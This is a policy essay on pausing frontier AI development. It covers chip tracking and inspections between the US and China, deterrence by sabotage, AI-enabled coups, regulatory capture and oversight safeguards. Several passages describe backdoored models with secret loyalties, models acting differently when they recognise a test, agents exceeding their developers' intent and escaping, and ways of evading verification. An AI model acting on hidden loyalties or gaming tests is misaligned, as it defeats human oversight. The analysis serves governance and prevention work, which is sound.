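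Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks people can keep control if monitoring and well-aligned AI stay ahead of misaligned AI. He doesn't expect them to stay ahead on the present path, according to thezvi, and his plan would need a cap on the rate of progress that he doesn't know how to set. Regulators could use results like these to help set the cap, allowing faster progress while the auditors' forecasts held up and slowing it when a new generation of models surprised the auditors. If a year at half speed improved none of these results, a second such year would probably achieve little, and the case for a much longer halt would be stronger.

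## Could a limit be verified, and would China keep to it?

Extra time for safety research is worth much less if a rival country uses it to catch up. If the United States stopped training more capable models and China carried on, China would eventually have the most capable ones. Amodei gives this as his first reason for rejecting a pause. Most supporters of a halt agree that this is a problem, which is why MIRI proposes a treaty led by both countries.

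### What would a year's halt do to the American lead?

Early in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps between four and 14 months. The estimate used benchmark scores of released models, so it leaves out models that companies haven't released. If American companies hold models back for three months and Chinese companies for one, an apparent gap of seven months is really nine. Benchmarks also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run, which depends on its chips.

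The table shows where a rival would stand after the leader had stopped for a year, with the lead measured in months of progress at the old pace.

| The rival's speed during the halt | If it starts four months behind | If it starts seven months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8 months ahead | 5 months ahead |
| Half speed once it catches up | 4 months ahead | 2.5 months ahead |
| Half speed from the beginning | 2 months ahead | 1 month behind |

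The second row describes a rival that progresses partly by copying. One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic said in February that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. After a halt, the rival could still copy existing American models, so it would slow down only once it had caught up.

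A shortage of chips could slow China sooner, as in the last row. China depends on American chips, but it would keep the ones it has, so even a perfect embargo might not halve its speed within a year. If the United States halted alone for a year, it would therefore probably lose its lead, though it might fall only a few months behind. It could then use its much larger stock of chips to catch up, unless China had already automated enough of its research to pull away.

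This reasoning treats coming second as the worst outcome, but coming first is no better if nobody can control a superintelligence. A government that believed this would want to stop if its rival stopped too, and would race only if it feared the other side was cheating. Good inspections could remove that fear. But a government whose first choice is to race while its rival stops will cheat whenever it expects to get away with it, so an agreement with it needs penalties as well as inspectors. Outsiders can't be sure which description fits the Chinese or American government.

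### Keeping count of the chips

No international register of advanced chips exists yet, but a treaty body could register each chip when it left the factory and require owners to report every sale or move. The register would show that chips were missing, but not where they had gone. The Tom's Hardware article *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* explains that Nvidia sells most of its data-centre chips through intermediaries, and that individual chips are much harder to trace once they are in servers.

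A simple count can reveal missing chips, as in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. More than a third were missing from Nvidia's count. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch says it is possible that none of the missing processors reached China.

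Officials were slow to act on their suspicions about Megaspeed. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and sent agents to the company in June 2025, according to the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice on Megaspeed* (2026). It did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the former White House official Chris McGuire doubted the wording would stop sales of chips made abroad. Commerce says the wording does stop those sales.

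Most of the missing processors were newer models, so Epoch counts them as equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. That is enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in a little over four months. The blacklisting came 17 months after the inspection.

Smuggling as a whole is much larger. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways, from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from evidence of sales inside China. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's computing power but 3% of the world's. The interval is wide because so little is known about undetected smuggling. Epoch's central guess is that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted chips.

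Trade records alone reveal only a tiny part of the diversion of chips to China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. It also found Chinese universities and research institutions paying about $30,000 a chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held fewer than 500 chips.

Export controls are a harsh test of chip tracking, because China has never agreed to them and Epoch AI notes that reselling the banned chips is legal there. Under a treaty, Beijing would have to outlaw the trade and help find the chips. But if it chose to cheat, it would have far greater resources than a smuggler. Inspectors would also need access to China's own chip factories, since Nvidia's sales records don't cover chips made by Huawei.

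New checks on a chip's location would help. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The method can't locate a chip that its owner has disconnected, and it doesn't show what the chip is doing. After the scandal, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress may add chip-security rules to this year's defence bill.

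### Looking for hidden data centres

Governments can already look for large data centres from space without anyone's permission. Satellites can photograph construction and cooling equipment, and infrared sensors can pick up heat. Electricity use is another clue for anyone with access to the grid's records.

These methods would probably find a secret site with hundreds of thousands of chips. They would be much less reliable at finding a training run of 10^25 operations, which fits in an ordinary commercial data centre. An agency watching from outside also can't tell whether a known site is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.

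Anyone evading a limit could split training across several small sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that this decentralised training is increasingly successful, which makes hidden clusters harder to find. It suggests also checking suppliers' documents, news reports and social media posts, which might reveal that someone had ordered electrical transformers for a building with no declared purpose.

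### Inspectors in the building

Inspectors on site could match serial numbers to the register, install cameras and check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. In MIRI's draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose that countries accept continuous on-site verification of how declared clusters use their chips. They point out that American meat plants can't slaughter animals unless a government inspector is present.

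A single inspection of a data centre isn't enough, because the chips can be moved afterwards. Tom's Hardware describes smugglers who removed chips from servers after an inspection, and an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres to pass audits before sending the chips on. Inspectors could also check a building's design for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

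Inspectors could check a sample of chips rather than every one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to the largest clusters and opening randomly chosen racks, partly to protect trade secrets. If someone had tampered with 1% of a site's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If they had tampered with only 100 chips, the chance would fall to about 26%, but 100 chips are of little use for frontier training.

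Sampling works only for the chips at declared sites. Countries could train inspectors and start inspections within months of an agreement, because most of the work needs no new technology. But they would first have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most valuable buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, because a government would have a good excuse to turn inspectors away from one on an army base.

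### What are the chips computing?

If a treaty allows people to keep using AI, inspectors have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. Scher and colleagues suggest limiting how fast chips can exchange data.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each weight's update takes two bytes. Groups of chips training it on different examples would have to exchange about two terabytes after every step. Over a link of 1 gigabit a second, the speed of a good home connection, each exchange would take nearly four and a half hours, and 20,000 steps would take ten years. The same link could carry written answers to hundreds of thousands of users at once.

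Researchers have found ways to train with fewer exchanges. In 2023 Google DeepMind published a method in which groups of chips combined their results only once every 500 steps. In the example, that would cut the time spent on exchanges from ten years to about a week. DeepMind tested the method on small models, and it may work less well on the largest. Each group has to be big enough to hold the whole model, so inspectors could limit group size as well as link speed.

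Other checks, such as rerunning a sample of a company's declared work, are still in development. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that AI systems might one day review a company's code for compliance without revealing its secrets. It also warns that a model's capabilities are harder to monitor if the company keeps the model secret and uses it only internally. A speed limit based on capability would therefore be much harder to verify than a ban on large training runs.

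The draft treaty requires owners to turn off any chips that inspectors can't yet monitor well enough, and inspectors must confirm that the chips stay off. This crude solution would be effective, but if the monitoring technology wasn't ready, governments might have to shut down services that millions of people use.

### Whistleblowers and spies

An engineer may know about a secret training run that satellites can't detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says whistleblowers could be effective even if a developer spread the work over small clusters. Inspectors could also interview staff in private. A whistleblower programme would be cheap and quick to set up, but people in China would risk prison or worse by using it, and their families might suffer even if they escaped abroad.

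The history of biological weapons shows both the value of defectors and the danger of depending on them. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning these weapons. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet government secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

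Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, hack computers and recruit sources without waiting for a treaty. They would be important in finding undeclared sites and could tell inspectors where to look. But they make mistakes. Before the 2003 invasion, American and British agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. A government that relied on secret evidence to accuse China of cheating would also struggle to convince other countries without exposing its sources.

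### Would nuclear-style inspection be quick enough?

The International Atomic Energy Agency plans its inspections around how much material a country needs for a bomb and how quickly it could build one. For separated plutonium, the agency aims to detect the loss of 8 kilograms within about a month. An AI inspectorate would need a similar target. If training runs were limited to 10^25 operations, 10,000 missing H100s could complete a forbidden run in 29 days, so the inspectorate would have to notice the loss within that time and could not rely on an annual count.

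Nuclear inspectors have a large advantage over AI inspectors because enriching uranium leaves traces that they can collect with a cotton swab, sometimes years later. A data centre's operator can finish a training run, delete the records and send the model abroad over the internet, so AI inspectors would have to catch most violations as they happened.

The agency also learned not to trust declarations. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had visited regularly. Many countries have since accepted wider inspections that can include undeclared sites. An AI treaty would need to allow such inspections from the start.

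The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to accept arms inspectors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that Soviet objections held up arms control until the early 1970s, when both sides settled for satellites, overflights and other remote monitoring. They didn't agree to station inspectors outside each other's missile factories until 1987. Washington and Beijing might likewise begin with a limit they could check from a distance, such as a cap on the largest data centres.

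### What have Trump and Xi agreed?

When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", while China's statement calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The two governments' statements are otherwise almost identical.

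In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a China specialist at a consultancy, said an AI agent breaking into systems in either country would be a likely reason to use the planned channel. But he said both governments would first have to make their companies report serious incidents, then agree on when to notify each other. The United States has no general federal law requiring AI developers to report such incidents, so if an American company didn't disclose that an agent had escaped, the US government would have nothing to pass on to China.

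Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Beforehand, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks would cover testing methods as well as incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Afterwards, he said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision made with AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Trump said they would create some common safety mechanisms, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*, but he didn't explain what these were.

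None of the announced agreements limits training or provides for inspections. VOA quoted McGuire telling a panel that September's modest results might be close to the most the relationship could support. He thinks America leads but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes a freeze unattractive to both. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

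### Would Beijing keep a promise?

Xi said in Shenzhen that China and the US should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government could sincerely want to avoid losing control of a model and still hope to build the best one. Xi didn't offer to limit Chinese training or admit inspectors.

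China's record on other agreements suggests that checks matter. It has admitted international inspectors to its chemical plants since the 1990s under the treaty banning chemical weapons. In 2015 it promised the United States not to steal trade secrets by hacking, but that agreement included no formal inspections. Security companies saw fewer such attacks at first, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

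Chinese leaders have reasons to doubt American promises too. Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Xi might expect a later president to abandon an AI treaty as soon as American companies found a way to pull ahead. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, AsiaOne reports.

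#### Export controls and bargaining

Export controls are the main way the United States tries to preserve its lead. Amodei wants to keep them while seeking an agreement on safety. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence is the H200. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 American officials had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many years behind.

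Until November, Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* says Senator Maria Cantwell cited reports that Alibaba and ByteDance had trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. A new rule requires a licence for some chip exports if the supplier knows a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. It also extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although American-owned companies can avoid this by reporting on their chips. These companies' reports could become the start of a register. China's foreign and commerce ministries oppose the rule.

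American export controls on chips probably help to slow China down, which would make an American halt less risky. They also give Beijing a strong reason to build a separate supply chain that foreign inspectors know much less about. In one possible bargain, China could buy more chips suitable only for inference and, in return, let inspectors visit its data centres and factories. That would be a better use of the controls than keeping them in place until China no longer needs American chips.

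### Could the threat of sabotage replace a treaty?

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that no major power would let a rival build an AI system that could dominate it, and that each could stop the other by force. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage and covert cyberattacks on a training run. If these failed, it could attack power stations or bomb the data centres. Because both sides would know this, neither would try for a decisive lead.

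Threatening to attack a rival's data centres has a big advantage over a treaty, since neither government has to sign anything or trust the other. Large data centres are also easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest making this deterrent more stable by agreeing on what would provoke an attack and by building data centres away from cities.

But a state would still have to know when its rival was getting close, so sabotage requires much of the same information as a treaty but gives no one the right to inspect. AI development has no moment as easy to recognise as a nuclear launch, and research that improves a model may look like any other work. A nervous government might attack too early, while a confident one might wait until the rival's AI could defend itself.

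Damage to a training run may not last long. Developers can restart from a saved checkpoint, so an attack that wiped out a week's work would delay them by about a week. A government would have to destroy many of the chips to delay its rival by years, and the rival would probably regard that as an act of war.

Sabotage has sometimes made weapons programmes more secretive. Iraq responded to Israel's 1981 bombing of its Osirak reactor by expanding its secret effort to build a bomb. A government that expected attacks on its data centres would try to bury or disperse them, and decentralised training would make that easier. Sabotage might work as a last resort against a country that broke a treaty and refused to stop. Without a treaty, each side would have to guess from intelligence reports whether the other was about to win, and then decide whether to bomb it.

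## Who can be trusted with the power to control AI?

Inspectors who could search data centres, officials who could shut down a model, and a government that owned the models might all misuse their powers. But rejecting all three options would leave company executives, whom the public did not elect, to make the decisions about AI.

### What a few executives decide now

In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability. Hatheway acknowledges that people regarded this as responsible, but objects that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives, and that the next chief executive might choose differently.

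Outsiders can't easily check such decisions. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date for the training run it delayed in November, and that Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to begin. The author still believes the company moved the date, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

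Shareholders can usually replace a company's managers, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. Customers and rivals also restrain executives, because a company that abuses its position can lose business. This restraint would be much weaker if one company got so far ahead that nobody else sold anything comparable.

### How a small group could seize power with AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined the worst form of this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought. They start from the fact that nobody can take over a country alone. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Even an established dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders.

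If AI could do the jobs of people who might refuse a leader's orders, he could replace them with systems that would obey. He wouldn't have to replace the whole army, since small forces have carried out successful coups while other units stayed in barracks.

A head of state could openly demand AI systems that obey him personally. He might offer a reasonable-sounding argument, such as that military drones must follow the commander-in-chief without delay, but those drones would also follow his illegal orders.

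A secret loyalty would be harder to notice. Someone at an AI company could train a model to behave normally for its users but serve one person at critical moments. If the company used this model to build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them. An army that bought one of these models would unknowingly be installing a system that served that person.

A small group could also keep abilities that nobody else had. If AI research accelerated sharply inside one company, its leaders might have sole use, for several months, of AI systems able to do the work of thousands of expert hackers, weapons designers and political strategists. They could use these systems to plan a coup, sabotage any resistance, or gain control of military systems.

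The plotters would face serious obstacles. Armies test new equipment slowly, colleagues might expose the plan, and a rival company's AI might help to detect it. Current models would also be unreliable for this purpose, since the agents in the July break-in did things their developers didn't want. But better alignment would remove that last obstacle, because a perfectly aligned model does what its developers intend, even if they intend a coup.

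Davidson and his co-authors would have developers train models to refuse to help with coups, let outsiders check models for secret loyalties, and spread control of military AI among several people. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June that autonomous weapons should have to respond to court orders and legislation. Ojha writes in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei also supports limits on using these weapons at home and restrictions on companies that sell personal data.

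In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want Congress to require AI companies to be transparent about the documents setting out the values and principles they train their models to follow. This could reveal an instruction to obey one person if the company had written it down, but it would not reveal a secret loyalty.

### One national project or several companies?

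Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several competing ones. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.) Hadshar and Davidson, who wrote the paper, think one Western project would reduce commercial racing, though perhaps not by much. Regulation could also slow separate companies, and competition sometimes helps safety by giving companies a reason to examine each other's models.

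Merging US developers might not reduce racing with China, which could respond by merging its own. The US government would also find it politically harder to pause if it had justified its project as a way to beat China.

The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but it would be a more attractive target. If it grew larger than the separate companies combined, spies might have more people and buildings to target.

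Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would remove the rival developers with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. The merged project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so everyone else might have to use worse ones. It would probably also work more closely with the White House, because a president would not have to divide limited time among several projects.

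The government could let many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and could forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. But the government could later abandon these rules, whereas competing companies would have to keep selling their products to survive. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralisation would do more harm than good, though they stress how unsure they are.

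Their conclusion is persuasive as long as several companies stay close to the frontier. If one pulled far ahead, power would be similarly concentrated, but in a private company without even the formal accountability of a government project. Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, an unfinished research note, raises the possibility that the first AGI project could become a de facto world government if AI progress accelerated enough.

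Sharing control among countries might reduce that danger. In an interview with Forethought, Hadshar compared projects led by the United Nations, one government, private companies and a coalition. One model for a coalition is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and ten other countries founded in 1964. Its members jointly owned commercial infrastructure, and the United States initially held about 61%. A similar AI coalition would give America's allies some say, but if votes were allocated by investment, they might not be able to block US decisions.

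### Officials who can refuse permission

Licensing keeps the developers separate, but officials can use licences to reward friends and punish opponents. In September 1972 President Nixon said on a White House tape that the Washington Post's owner would have trouble renewing its television licences. Businessmen with ties to Nixon soon challenged the licences of two of the company's Florida stations. The challenges failed, but the company's share price fell sharply while they were pending.

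An AI regulator could do serious harm by delaying a model, even if it never refused a licence. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models, which a qualified agency could extend, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If officials held one company's model for 150 days and its competitor's for 60, the first company would lose three months. The leading companies are so close together that this could decide which of them leads the industry.

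Freedom Bunker also quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who hold the kill switch. That is unfair to Amodei's earlier work, because in June he wanted the law to limit the government's blocking power to four named risks and to protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He didn't say there what the protections would be, though Anthropic's October draft would require a judge's approval.

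### How much surveillance would a halt need?

In 2023, OpenAI argued that stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. OpenAI was building superintelligence, so it had an interest in making this argument. Inspectors enforcing a ban could at first concentrate on chip factories and large data centres, and most people would have no contact with inspectors.

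This would become harder if training methods kept improving. ControlAI proposes a 20-year halt. If the computing needed for the same result halved every year over that period, a single H100 could by the end match Grok 4's training run in about two weeks, and inspectors would have to watch everyone who owned even one such chip. Progress may well be slower, especially under MIRI's proposed ban on some research, but governments would have to watch researchers to enforce that ban.

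Nuclear secrecy gives some idea of what controlling AI could involve. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government won a temporary court order to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. There are far more AI researchers than bomb designers, and much of what they study has ordinary uses.

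In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that if small groups could one day easily destroy civilisation, preventing it might require the extreme measure of constantly monitoring everybody. Some readers might consider such surveillance worse than the danger it is meant to prevent.

Whoever controlled the approved research centres in Fithian and Holliday's plan would have training chips that nobody else was allowed to keep, so they could start secret training with few rivals able to respond. They would need to be inspected by outsiders as much as any company does now.

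The risk that governments will abuse the power to enforce a halt grows with the length of the halt. Supporters of a halt could reduce this risk by writing limits into the treaty at the start. For example, inspectors might be allowed to see how many operations a chip performed, but not what users asked a model. The treaty could also forbid governments to use the information for ordinary policing.

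### Would the companies capture their regulator?

Regulatory capture happens when an agency serves the industry it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because companies know more than their regulators, offer jobs to agency staff, and care much more about each rule than ordinary voters do. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline market for 40 years and never approved a new major carrier.

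In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Albergotti thought Anthropic's founders were sincere. Even if they are, they could still write rules that suit their own company.

#### An oversight body run by the industry

In September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body, according to Taha in *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. Demis Hassabis had proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would fund the body, partly so that it could afford good researchers. Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies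 of forming a "cartel". Gabriela Ramos objected in The Tribune that the companies would have too much influence over how the body was organised and run.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. Even so, the SEC found in 1996 that FINRA's predecessor had failed to police dealers who discouraged one another from offering investors better prices.

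Nuclear power offers a more encouraging example of self-regulation. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. They had a strong reason to be strict, because another accident could have turned the public against all of them, and they knew the federal regulator would step in if the institute did nothing. An AI industry body without such a regulator would be much weaker.

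Anthropic's more recent proposals don't depend on self-regulation. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November Amodei called for compulsory testing by government agencies or outside organisations they license. An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to its training pause as evidence that the company acts on its concerns.

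#### Rules that keep competitors out

Townhall argues that large companies can easily absorb the cost of an audit while start-ups can't. A $5 million audit would equal about 0.006% of Anthropic's annual sales at the December rate, but half the annual sales of a company that brings in $10 million.

The companies can reply that Amodei's outline and FRONTIER both largely exempt start-ups. If Congress kept the exemptions, they would resolve most of the objection. They would help less if a new company that trained a frontier model before it had customers still had to meet the rules.

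A rule that every developer must be able to recall or shut down its models would be a problem for open-weight developers, because nobody can recall published weights. Meta would have more trouble with this rule than with a federal approval process. Townhall considers Meta the competitor most at risk from an approval process, but Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year and can afford auditors. A recall rule might be necessary for a model that could help make a biological weapon, but applying it to every large model would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from competition without a good safety reason.

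#### Auditors who depend on those they audit

Sacks also disputes METR's independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. Townhall notes that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, both Anthropic investors, fund AI safety groups, and expects the government's future advisers to come from groups like these.

A shared donor doesn't show that an auditor has hidden anything. METR has published weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring, which a captured auditor would have had reason to conceal. Its November finding that Anthropic was moving faster is weaker evidence of independence, because Amodei was already saying so. METR also depends on companies for access, and an evaluator that criticises one too harshly may not be invited back.

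Money remains a problem for new evaluators. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that evaluators need a workable way to fund what they do. If a regulator collected the fees and assigned the work, it would need published rules for choosing evaluators. Otherwise, evaluators would depend on the regulator's favour.

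### Which safeguards have worked?

#### Separating the promoter from the regulator

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics thought it neglected safety, and Congress divided the agency in 1974, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The split didn't prevent every failure, but it removed a conflict of interest. Congress may be about to create a similar conflict by putting the AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business.

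Dividing authority among several agencies can fail if companies can choose which one supervises them. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and was funded by fees from the firms it supervised. The next year Washington Mutual, which provided more than a tenth of the office's income, became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress then abolished the office. AI companies that could choose their own auditors could also pick lenient ones.

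#### Courts, reports to Congress and expiry dates

American intelligence agencies have had special oversight since the 1970s, when Senate investigators found that they had spied illegally on citizens. Congress set up permanent committees to receive secret reports, and a secret court to approve some surveillance. From 1979 to 2012 the court turned down 11 of about 34,000 applications, though it approved others only after making the government change them.

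In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. Some members of Congress knew, but secrecy rules stopped them from telling the public. At an open hearing in 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence about mass collection, and the director denied it. Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the programme three months later.

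An ordinary appeals court, hearing arguments from both sides, ruled in May 2015 that the law didn't authorise the programme. The relevant part of the law had a sunset clause, so it would expire a few weeks later unless Congress renewed it. Congress passed a replacement that ended the bulk collection. Open courts and the sunset clause had led to the end of a practice that secret oversight had failed to stop.

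An AI law could use both judicial review and expiry dates. Orders to stop a model could go before a judge within days, with a lawyer for the company present. Congress could make the surveillance powers used to enforce a halt expire every few years unless renewed, while leaving the halt itself in place. If the halt expired too, a deadlocked Congress might let AI development restart by accident.

#### Publishing the results

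Bank supervisors keep most of their findings secret, but in May 2009 they published the results of stress tests on the 19 largest American banks. Ten of the banks needed to raise about $75 billion more in total. The figures helped calm investors, who could see which banks were weak and by how much. AI auditors could also publish their main results while withholding instructions that would help an attacker. OpenAI bans publishing results about internal-only models, which rules this out for some of the most important systems.

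#### Shares without votes

The US government has owned shares in private companies without trying to run them. During the financial crisis it put about $205 billion into some 700 banks, mostly through shares without ordinary voting rights, and got back more than it had invested. Kalash would add a ban on favouring a partly state-owned AI company in government contracts, and would have the state negotiate access to essential model infrastructure if a company failed. The bank shares were a temporary rescue, so they are weak evidence of what officials would do with a permanent stake in a company worth over $1 trillion.

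#### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who can reveal a secret loyalty or an unreported training run, but they need someone willing to act on what they say. In the 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, reported that its owner was breaking the rules for handling spent fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had known about the practice for years. After Time magazine put his story on its cover in 1996, the agency barred the plant's reactors from restarting without the commissioners' approval.

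AI employees already fear the consequences of talking to outsiders. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees this autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes his account and says it remains committed to outside assessment. A law protecting reports to approved evaluators, as well as to the government, would make such disputes less likely to deter employees from speaking.

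#### Safeguards inside the model

There is no track record in any industry to show whether an AI would refuse an unlawful order. Developers can train a model to refuse and test it in simulated coups, but a model that recognises the test may behave differently in a real coup. Someone with access to the weights could also train the model to stop refusing. An army that relied on AI would therefore still need people who could refuse such orders, in jobs that its commanders couldn't quietly automate.

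## What each option would cost, and what the public will accept

If Congress halted frontier development tomorrow, people could still use the models companies have already released. Businesses could find new uses for them, and Rodriguez thinks today's models alone could still transform science, medicine and the economy. Open-weight models would keep spreading. Much of the harm people already complain about would also continue, because a halt wouldn't take capable models away from criminals or bring back jobs that AI had replaced.

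The cost of a halt is therefore whatever future models would have added, plus the losses of everyone who has already invested in them.

### What would investors lose?

Anthropic and OpenAI have together committed to about $1.6 trillion in future payments, which they expected to fund by selling better models. If a pause left them with only existing models to sell, they might not be able to pay, and chipmakers, data-centre builders and lenders would share the losses. The chips wouldn't be wasted if they could run existing models for customers instead of training new ones.

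A halt would cause share prices to fall well before anyone had to pay its other costs. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November, according to Lau and colleagues, even though its chips were as useful as before. A halt would give investors a much better reason to sell than his resignation did.

If AI-related shares lost $5 trillion, Americans might spend about $150 billion less a year, or about half a per cent of the US economy. This is based on economists' frequent estimate that annual spending falls by about 3 cents for every dollar of share wealth lost. Cancelled construction would reduce spending further. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI*, an opinion article in The Contrarian, repeats a claim by unnamed experts that the country would already be in recession without AI spending. Its author wants more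 regulation, so she has no obvious reason to exaggerate the cost of a halt, but she gives no figures. A halt would also stop only part of AI spending.

Most people who discuss these costs have a stake in how large they seem. AI companies want to protect their valuations, and Trump sees AI as driving the stock market, AP reports. Rodriguez wants AI to slow down, and her argument is stronger if existing models can provide most of the benefits.

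### Auditing is cheap, and pacing is harder to price

If an embedded evaluator costs $1 million a year, METR's six researchers at Anthropic cost $6 million, or less than 0.01% of the company's annual sales at the December rate. A team of 65, the size of the one that supervised JPMorgan, would cost less than 0.1%. OpenAI's 20% estimate for its extra monitoring suggests that the main expense is acting on what auditors find.

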